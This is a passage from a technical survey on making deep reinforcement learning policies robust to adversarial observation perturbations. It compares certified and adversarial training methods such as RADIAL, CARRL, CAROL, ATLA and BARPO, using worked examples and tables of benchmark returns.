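where $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the upper and lower bounds from interval propagation. The term $\frac12 d_y$ demands a safety margin.

In the two-unit example, the Q-values at the observation are 1.2 for "left" and 0.8 for "right", so $d_y=0.4$. The upper bound for "right" is 1.1 and the lower bound for "left" is 0.9, so the loss is $0.4\cdot(0.2+0.2)=0.16$. No perturbation within the budget can make the policy go right, but training will still change the weights to satisfy the bounds. If the two Q-values had been almost equal, the loss would have been close to zero.

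With PPO, RADIAL instead assumes the least favourable action probabilities that the bounds allow. It uses the lower bound for actions that turned out better than expected and the upper bound for those that turned out worse.

On RoadRunner, RADIAL and SA regularization had similar returns under PGD at the training budget of 1/255 (44,445 and 44,300). At 5/255, RADIAL's return was 23,820, compared with 3,350 for SA regularization. On Pong, the SA policy had the higher certification rate at 1/255 (100%, compared with 89%), but at 5/255 it scored −19.75 while RADIAL won every point. A certificate for one budget is therefore a poor predictor of robustness at larger ones. RADIAL took 17 hours to train per game, half as long as SA regularization on the same hardware.

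Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. On unseen levels of Fruitbot, ordinary PPO and RADIAL both scored 26.1 without an attack. A PGD attack with perturbations of up to 5/255 reduced PPO's score to 8.5 but RADIAL's only to 25.8. How much RADIAL lowers the score without an attack depends on the game. On the training levels of Jumper, it scored 6.6, compared with 8.7 for ordinary PPO.

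The paper proposes a quick test called greedy worst-case reward. At every step, the test takes the action with the lowest Q-value among those the bounds don't rule out. This needs a single episode, whereas *CROP*'s search follows every branch. In short tests on Freeway, the two methods usually agreed. On RoadRunner, the SA policy that earned 44,300 under PGD earned 0 in this test with the same budget. Either PGD was weak or the bounds allowed actions that no perturbation could cause, so the policy's true worst case remains unknown.

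Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for methods like theirs, because training provides no certificate for observations it didn't include. An observation has a certificate only if someone runs the verifier on the finished policy at that observation.

### Choosing the best worst case

CARRL, by Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, runs the verifier while the policy is in use. It leaves a trained DQN as it is and changes only how the agent picks its action. The true state must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the observation $\hat s$, so CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that whole box and takes the action with the highest one:

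$$a=\arg\max_a\,\underline Q(\hat s,a).$$

For example, a robot sees a pedestrian at some distance. Going straight has a Q-value of 0.9 at the observed position, but its bounds range from 0.1 to 1.0 because the pedestrian may be closer. Swerving has a Q-value of 0.7, with bounds from 0.6 to 0.8. An ordinary DQN policy goes straight because that has the higher Q-value, while CARRL swerves because that has the higher lower bound. CARRL also limits the regret, which is how much better the best action for the true state could be than the chosen one. In this example, the regret is at most $1.0-0.6=0.4$.

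This certificate relies on the network's Q-value estimates, so it is only as accurate as they are. These estimates also don't account for interference after the current step, so the regret limit doesn't bound the return under a sustained attack.

On CartPole, a perturbation of 0.075 reduced the ordinary policy's return from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. The attack was designed for an agent that chose its actions in the ordinary way, so an attacker who knew about CARRL might have done more damage. With CARRL, each decision took 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.24. In Pong, the attack moved the ball by a few pixels, and CARRL ran the network on every possible ball position. Everett and colleagues also let the user set a separate budget for each component, which suits sensors with different units.

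Assuming too large an error makes the agent too cautious. In the pedestrian task, the reward dropped once the assumed error exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot ran away and never reached its goal. This happened partly because the bounds were looser and partly because the cautious robot entered states that were rare in training, where its Q-values were less reliable. Tighter bounds from a slower method changed less than 1% of the decisions for errors below 0.1, so loose bounds were a problem only when the assumed error was large.

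### Bounding whole trajectories with a learned model

CAROL, the method of Yang and colleagues, bounds the return over several steps. Such a bound normally requires equations for the dynamics, but CAROL instead learns a model of the environment from recorded steps. It then follows a box of possible states through the policy and the model, much as a reachability tool does, and widens the box at each step by the model's measured error.

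In the paper's example, the state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the observed state, and both the next state and the reward equal the state plus the action. Two steps without an attack earn $2+4=6$. If each observation may be off by 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the next state between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation then lies between 1 and 3, and so does the second action. The lowest total is $1.5+2.5=4$. (The full example also has random noise with mean zero, which doesn't change the expected return.)

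CAROL's robustness loss is the difference between the return without an attack and this lower bound, which is 2 here. Training maximizes the ordinary return while keeping the loss below a chosen limit, and it increases the loss's weight as long as the loss exceeds that limit. In the experiments, the loss covered only one step ahead, and the program used longer horizons only to verify the finished policy.

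An inaccurate model can invalidate the certificate. The model's error stays within the measured limit only with probability $1-\delta_E$ per step. For a horizon of $T$ steps and $N$ sampled starts, the paper's theorem guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the true return under attack is at least

$$\hat R-\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}[R^{\#}]}{\delta N}}-\bigl(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\bigr)\,C.$$

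$\hat R$ is the average computed bound, $R^{\#}$ is the bound for a single sampled trajectory, and $C$ reflects how much error a wrong prediction can introduce into the calculation. The experiments used $\delta_E=0.1$, so the factor multiplying $C$ is 0.65 after ten steps and 0.88 after twenty. $C$ grows exponentially with the horizon if the policy and the model together enlarge deviations. The published results are the averages $\hat R$, before these subtractions.

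The model's error is also measured on recorded data, and an attacker may push the robot into states that are rare in those data, where the model could be much less accurate.

Yang and colleagues trained policies for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant with budgets of 0.05 or 0.075, but their main certificates cover a budget of 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Certified returns were consistently better with CAROL than with SA regularization or RADIAL. But the bounds became poor by 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. On Walker2d, the bounds were reasonable over longer horizons when Yang and colleagues assumed a perfect model, so model error was part of the problem there.

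Under the MAD attack at the full training budget, CAROL scored 5,362 on Ant, about the same as SA regularization (5,327), while the undefended version of the same algorithm scored 406. On HalfCheetah, CAROL scored 3,962 and the best alternative scored 3,410. On Walker2d, CAROL scored 3,774 and SA regularization scored 4,444. MAD barely harmed even the undefended Walker2d policy, so that result is weak evidence of how robust either method is to stronger attacks.

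### Training for a larger certified radius

Policy smoothing certifies a return by adding random noise to every observation, and the usual preparation is to train the policy with the same noise. Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't directly improve the certificate. Their method, CAMP, is for DQN policies and also widens the gap between the two highest Q-values, because a wider gap lets the policy keep its action under a larger perturbation. The penalty is

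$$\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;\eta-[Q(s+\delta,a_1)-Q(s+\delta,a_2)]\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ is the noise, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the best and second-best actions, and $\eta$ is the desired gap.

Suppose training lowers the second-best action's Q-value in the Mountain Car example for *CROP*, widening the gap from 0.4 to 4. The certified radius for that decision then rises about tenfold, to $0.03\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. But the action's actual return hasn't fallen, so the Q-values no longer estimate returns correctly. Wang and colleagues found that adding the penalty to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate Q-values and destabilized training.

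CAMP therefore trains two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the usual way from noisy observations. A cross-entropy loss on the two networks' action probabilities trains the primary network to favour the same actions, while the penalty widens the gaps between its Q-values. Those Q-values don't have to match the actual returns. The certificate comes from the returns that the noisy policy collects in many test episodes, so distorted Q-values can't invalidate it.

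According to Wang and colleagues, CAMP at best doubled the certified expected return of earlier methods. It works only for policies that choose from a list of actions.

### Propagating sets through actor and critic

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train DDPG policies on sets that preserve the relations that intervals lose. They use zonotopes, which consist of a centre $c$ and a matrix of directions $G$:

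$$\{\,c+G\beta : \beta_i\in[-1,1]\,\}.$$

In the two-unit example, $x_1=0.5+0.1\beta_1$ and $x_2=0.2+0.1\beta_2$. The value of "right" is $0.8+0.2\beta_1-0.1\beta_2$ and that of "left" is $1.2+0.2\beta_1+0.1\beta_2$. Subtracting the value of "right" from that of "left" cancels $\beta_1$ and leaves $0.4+0.2\beta_2$. As $\beta_2$ varies from $-1$ to $1$, this gives the exact range of the difference, 0.2 to 0.6. When a ReLU can switch between zero and positive, the program approximates it with a line and adds a new $\beta$ term for the error.

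At each training step, the program passes the whole box of possible observations through the actor and obtains a zonotope of possible actions. The ordinary DDPG gradient moves the zonotope's centre towards actions with higher estimated returns. A second loss term shrinks the zonotope by penalizing the logarithm of its diameter. Because of the logarithm, overestimating the diameter by a constant factor doesn't change the penalty's gradient. But halving the diameter reduces the loss by the same amount however small it already is, so weighting this term too heavily can still make the policy's actions vary too little with its observations.

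A more elaborate version also propagates the action set through the critic and penalizes the spread of Q-values. Like RADIAL's weighting, this lets actions vary as long as their estimated values don't. The simpler version took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as ordinary DDPG, and the elaborate one took four to five times as long.

Wendl and colleagues then used known equations to compute reachable sets, allowing a false observation at every step. They derived a guaranteed minimum return from these sets in tasks where the reward measures the distance from a target. Their policies tolerated perturbations up to nine times as large before verification failed. On a navigation task, the verification tool CORA took 2 seconds on their policy and 423 on an ordinary one. Two of the three other tools, which don't rely on zonotopes, verified only their policy.

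Policies trained against gradient attacks had no better guaranteed returns than ordinary ones. Wendl and colleagues conclude that such policies resist only the attacks they were trained on. The bounds alone don't establish this, because a low guaranteed return can also result from a loose verifier bound, as with the Pong policy whose actions no verifier could certify. The result still favours training on sets for a developer who needs a proof.

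The benefit came with more cautious behaviour. In a task where a quadrotor had to fly to a given height, the set-trained policy climbed more slowly than the ordinary one and did worse when perturbations were small or absent. The verified tasks were also small and used networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Wendl and colleagues could test the Hopper policy only with random noise and MAD, because current tools can't verify Hopper's dynamics.

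### Comparison with abstract training

| Method | Dynamics needed | Inputs handled | Certificate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularization | None | Images; robots with up to 376 components | Step-wise | Bounds at every update |
| RADIAL | None | Images; robots | Step-wise | About half the training time of SA regularization |
| CARRL | None | Small control tasks; Pong by listing ball positions | Regret in estimated Q-values at one step | 3 to 6 times longer per decision |
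| CAROL | A learned model | Robots with up to 111 components | Return over a few steps, if the model is accurate | Learning and checking the model |
| CAMP | None, but many test episodes | Tasks with a list of actions | Expected return within a total budget | A second network; noise in use |
| Set-based training | Equations, for verification only | Small control tasks | Closed-loop, including false observations | Up to five times longer training |
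| Abstract training | Equations, for verification only | Up to about six components with constant actions | Closed-loop, with true observations | Exponential growth in the number of cells |

Methods that certify single decisions scale best, even to images, because they need neither equations nor a grid. However, their certificates rarely extend to the return.

The main options for closed-loop proofs are cells and set-based training, and both have worked only on small tasks. Cells are better for large networks and for properties without a time limit. Set-based training avoids the jumps at cell edges and doesn't need a finer input when a proof fails.

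The most important difference is what the certificates cover. *Trainify*'s proof assumes true observations, whereas set-based training includes false ones in both the loss and the proof, so the same finished network has a guaranteed return under attack. Set-based training is therefore the stronger existing candidate for providing proof and robustness together, at least on small tasks with known equations. However, no published study compares the two approaches on the same tasks with the same budgets. A graph that covers false observations could also give policies trained on cells the same kind of certificate.

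## Training against an attacker and the cost in ordinary reward

Training on bounds or cells makes a policy easier to verify. Training it under attack instead gives no certificate, but this needs no equations for the dynamics and works on robots with more than a hundred sensor readings. Policies trained this way are also the standard a verified policy has to meet. If a policy with a certificate loses more reward under attack than they do, its certificate comes with a loss of robustness.

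### Alternating between policy and attacker

The earliest attempts trained policies against weak gradient attacks. Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that in one of them, by Behzadan and Munir, training under attack raised the attacked Pong score only from −21 to −5, where a perfect score is 21.

SA-RL, the learned attacker, is much stronger. Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore built a training method around it, called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It repeats three steps:

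1. Keep the adversary fixed, run the policy on its false observations, and record those observations, the actions and the rewards.
2. Update the policy with PPO to earn more reward on such observations.
3. Keep the policy fixed and update the adversary against it, as in the SA-RL attack.

The value estimate that guides step 2 also has to use the false observations. Training it on true states gave worse results.

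When the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observed process, so earlier observations can help it work out the true state. Zhang and colleagues show this on a small grid with traps, where the adversary can shift the observed position by one square. The best ordinary policy repeatedly runs into a trap. That policy is an exact table, so neural network errors can't be the cause. A controller with eight memory states earns nearly the full reward against the same adversary. So they also trained policies with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory between steps.

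Each cell below gives the natural return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | SA regularization | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and SA regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
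| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than SA regularization on all four tasks, although the paper's text reports that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d. Memory without an adversary in training did not protect the policy either, and its reward fell to −886 on HalfCheetah. The combination in the last column was the most robust on all four tasks, plausibly because SA regularization makes the network less sensitive, while training against the adversary leads the policy to avoid situations where a false observation is dangerous.

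### Extra cost and typical failures

ATLA trained for 5 million steps on three of the four tasks, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. When Andam and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps on HalfCheetah, ATLA still took about twice as long as PPO, and a version that trains against PA-AD took almost four times as long. The developer also has to tune the adversary's learning rates.

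When adversarial training fails, it is often because the adversary learns too slowly to challenge the policy. On Ant, the adversary must choose 111 sensor errors at every step, which may be why ATLA alone scored only 33. In other cases, the policy withstands only the kind of attacker it trained against. The combined Ant policy, for example, failed badly under the PA-AD attack.

Progress during training is also uneven. Under the RS attack, the combined Walker2d policy earned 1,744 after 40% of training, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. The Hopper policy fell from 3,181 to 2,244 in the last fifth of training. A developer should therefore save several versions and test each one under attack.

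Results may not carry over to another setup. When Andam and colleagues retrained ATLA without memory, its lowest return under attack was 343 on HalfCheetah and 222 on Walker2d, compared with 2,170 and 2,213 in the original paper. They used many more attackers, but also fewer training steps and a newer simulator, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Their Walker2d policy had a natural return of 6,132, about twice the original, which suggests that the adversary had little influence on what the policy learned.

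### Estimating the attack from ordinary episodes

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues proposed a method that accounts for attacks over many steps without training an attacker. Adversarial importance sampling (Advis) collects ordinary episodes and computes bounds on how far a perturbation could shift each action. From these bounds it derives RADIAL's pessimistic action probabilities $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$, which make good actions less likely. It then weights each episode's return by

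$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and averages the weighted returns to estimate the return under attack. Training adds a loss that either raises this estimate or shrinks its distance from the ordinary return.

The product becomes extreme over long episodes. If an attack could lower the probability of each recorded action from 0.5 to 0.4, the weight would be 0.11 after ten steps and about $2\times10^{-10}$ after a hundred. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode and raises the budget gradually. It can also rescale the weights to sum to 1.

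The estimate is approximate because the pessimistic probabilities generally don't add up to 1 over all actions, so no real policy could have them. The choice of good actions also depends on returns from episodes without an attack, so the method can miss the harm from later false observations.

Advis nevertheless had the highest worst-case return of six methods on all three tasks tested: 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. Its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah was only 83 points, with three training runs per method. On Hopper, its natural return of 2,600 was the lowest of the six. With similar batch sizes, Advis took about 1.4 times as long to train as PPO.

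### Why there may be no best policy under attack

In an ordinary decision process, a single policy is best in every state. If one policy does better in state A and another in state B, the agent can copy whichever is better in the state it observes. This fails under attack because the agent may not know which state it is in. Changing its response to one observation affects every true state that the adversary can disguise as that observation.

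Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove this with a three-state example. Because the adversary can present any state as any other, a policy can have the full value of 100 in two of the states only if it always takes the first action, whatever it observes. Its value in the third state is then 0, while a policy that chooses each action with equal probability has a value of 50 there. So no policy that sees only the current observation can do at least as well as every other policy in all three states.

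A developer who knows how often episodes begin in each state can still choose between the policies. If episodes begin in the third state with probability $q$, always taking the first action earns an average reward of $100(1-q)$, while flipping a coin earns 50, so the coin flip is better when $q$ exceeds one half.

Li and colleagues reply, as in their work on DQN, that robustness need not, in principle, reduce ordinary reward if perturbations never change which action is best. In that case, the policy that earns the most reward without an attacker loses none under attack.

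### How often the condition holds

Li and colleagues consider the condition realistic for most practical tasks, but their experiments on simulated robots measure returns, not how often the condition holds. In a task with few actions, a developer could check it by measuring how far each visited state is from the nearest state with a different best action.

Such a count can be misleading. In Mountain Car, the exceptions are rare but include the car's starting state, which is enough for an attack to succeed.

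With real-valued actions, by contrast, the condition can fail even when an attack does little damage. The best torque for a robot normally shifts a little whenever the state does, so the condition, taken literally, fails almost everywhere. Suppose an agent at position $x$ chooses a push $a$, moves to $x+a$ and receives a penalty equal to the square of its new position. The best push is $-x$, which differs from state to state, so the condition fails in every state. But if the observed position is off by up to 0.15, the agent ends up at most 0.15 from the target at 0, and its penalty is at most 0.0225 per step, compared with 1 per step for staying at position 1.

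A better test is therefore how much return the best available policy loses under attack. By that test, robustness and ordinary reward conflict only slightly, if at all, on the four Atari games where CAR-DQN kept nearly its full return.

### Robust policies with poor returns

In practice, training against an attacker can greatly reduce ordinary reward. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with adversarial training. Their attacker, which is simpler than ATLA's, takes ten gradient steps at each recorded state to search for the false observation that most reduces PPO's training objective. The table shows the natural return and the lowest return under six attacks, for the median of 17 policies.

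| Task | Ordinary PPO | Trained against the strongest attack | Loss of natural return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 32% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 55% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 72% |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 68% |

The worst-case return rose on every task, but an attack can take much less from an Ant policy that earns 1,709 than from one that earns 5,381. On Humanoid, the largest task, the natural return fell from 5,227 to 551. The critic attack even raised the return of the robust Hopper policy, from 2,101 to 3,156. A policy that earns more when its observations are wrong has clearly not learned the task well, so robustness did not require losing all of that return.

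### Fragile and sticky stationary points

Li and colleagues attribute the cost in ordinary reward to how gradient training searches for a policy. Training adjusts the weights to raise the return and stops at a stationary point, where no small change helps. That point may not be the best policy. Ordinary training tends to stop at high-return policies that are easy to attack. Training against the strongest attack lowers the score of every fragile policy, which leaves robust policies as separate peaks with valleys between them, and training can get stuck on a low peak.

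Their two-state example shows how. State 2 gives a reward of 0.5 per step whatever the agent does. In state 1, the first action carries a penalty of 0.45 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.3, while the second carries a penalty of 0.1 and leads there with probability 0.01. In state 2, the first action keeps the agent there with probability 0.8, and the second returns it to state 1 with probability 0.99. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can make either state look like the other to the agent.

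Averaged over the two starting states, always taking the first action has a value of 1.03, the highest possible, and always taking the second has a value of −0.65. Both policies ignore their observations, so an attack can't change either value.

Suppose training starts with a policy that takes the second action in every state. Without an adversary, the policy can first learn to take the first action in state 2, which raises its value from −0.65 to 0.23, and then in state 1, which raises it to 1.03. With an adversary, the first of these changes lowers the value from −0.65 to −2.09. The policy now acts differently in the two states, so the adversary can swap the observations and make it take the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2.

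The policy could avoid this by changing its behaviour in both states at the same rate. Let $b$ be the probability of the first action in either state. Solving the Bellman equations gives an average value of

$$V(b)=\frac{-0.0646-0.1278\,b+0.2489\,b^2}{0.1-0.045\,b}.$$

This falls from −0.65 at $b=0$ to about −0.94 at $b=0.35$, and doesn't return to its starting level until $b$ reaches 0.63. Gradient training would have to go through a long decline before any gain, so it stays where it is. In a simple process of this kind, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor policy.

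The best action here is the same in both states, so the condition of Li and colleagues holds and the best policy is also fully robust, but training can get stuck before finding it. Large networks may not get stuck for the same reason as in this example, since they can move in many more directions.

### Weakening the attacker

If the strongest adversary creates the valleys, a weaker one should make them shallower. BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization), the method of Li and colleagues, changes what the adversary looks for:

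1. Run the current policy without an attack and record the episodes.
2. At each recorded state, search for the allowed observation that changes the action probabilities most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Update the policy so that, on this false observation, it favours the actions that turned out well and avoids those that turned out badly.
4. Add the ordinary PPO objective, which Li and colleagues call guidance, so that the policy also keeps improving on true observations.

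Like the MAD attack, the adversary in step 2 searches for the largest change in action, whether or not that change does harm. Li and colleagues justify this with a theorem. If an attacker lowers the return by small gradient steps, the drop in return is at least proportional to the divergence, as long as the divergence is small. The theorem doesn't imply that the largest change in action does the most damage. For example, MAD barely harmed their ordinary Walker2d policy. But a training adversary doesn't need to be the strongest one if the resulting policy withstands stronger attacks.

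SA regularization uses the same search but penalizes changes in the action, whereas BARPO allows the action to change if the new action still earns reward.

| Task | SA regularization | BARPO without guidance | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,875 / 997 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,780 / 1,443 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
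| Ant | 5,367 / 2,355 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On every task, BARPO achieved higher natural and worst-case returns than training against the strongest attack. Its natural return was higher than ordinary PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, but 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. It took about twice as long to train as ordinary PPO.

Guidance alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Li and colleagues added guidance to training against the strongest attack, the natural return on HalfCheetah recovered to 4,997, but the worst-case return stayed at about 1,085. Weakening the adversary raised the worst-case return to 3,181. This is good evidence that training against the strongest adversary works poorly, whether or not sticky stationary points are the reason.

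On Hopper, no method in the study kept half its natural return under the strongest attack. Either some loss is unavoidable there or all the training methods are inadequate. BARPO wasn't among the six methods that Andam and colleagues tested against thousands of attackers, so its worst-case returns may be lower than reported.

### Choosing a budget when attacks are rare

If attacks occur in a share $p$ of episodes, the expected return is

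$$(1-p)\,R_{\text{natural}}+p\,R_{\text{attacked}}.$$

BARPO's weight $\kappa$ sets how much the attacked objective counts relative to the ordinary one. The table applies the formula to the returns that Li and colleagues measured on HalfCheetah.

| Policy | Natural / worst attacked return | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 20% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,048 / −213 | 4,995 | 3,996 | 313 |
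| BARPO, $\kappa=0.1$ | 5,133 / 749 | 5,089 | 4,256 | 1,187 |
| BARPO, $\kappa=0.3$ | 4,837 / 3,181 | 4,820 | 4,506 | 3,347 |
| BARPO, $\kappa=1$ | 3,843 / 3,436 | 3,839 | 3,762 | 3,477 |
| Trained against the strongest attack | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,409 | 1,345 | 1,112 |

The lightest weight is best if attackers interfere in fewer than about 11% of episodes, and the middle weight is best between about 11% and 80%. Training against the strongest attack is never the best choice, and it beats ordinary PPO only if attacks occur in more than 74% of episodes.

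The same calculation works for the training budget. Suppose attackers shift the observations by up to 0.05 in 2% of episodes and by up to 0.15 in 0.1%, and a developer has measured these invented returns:

| Training budget | No attack | Attack of 0.05 | Attack of 0.15 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 4,915 |
| 0.05 | 4,950 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4,937 |
| 0.15 | 4,500 | 4,400 | 3,500 | 4,497 |

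A budget of 0.05 is best by a small margin. Training for the largest attack, with a budget of 0.15, lowers the average return by 440 points per episode, which is too much if a failure only means a low score. But if the large attack also breaks the robot unless the policy trained with that budget, 0.15 is the best choice when the damage is equivalent to losing more than $440/0.001=440{,}000$ points. For rare attacks, the damage from a failure can therefore matter more than the returns in a benchmark table.

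Both inputs to this calculation tend to be too optimistic. The return measured under attack is only an upper bound on the true worst-case return. Attackers may also target fragile policies more often because they are easier to break, so a developer should assume a higher attack rate $p$ for fragile policies than for robust ones.
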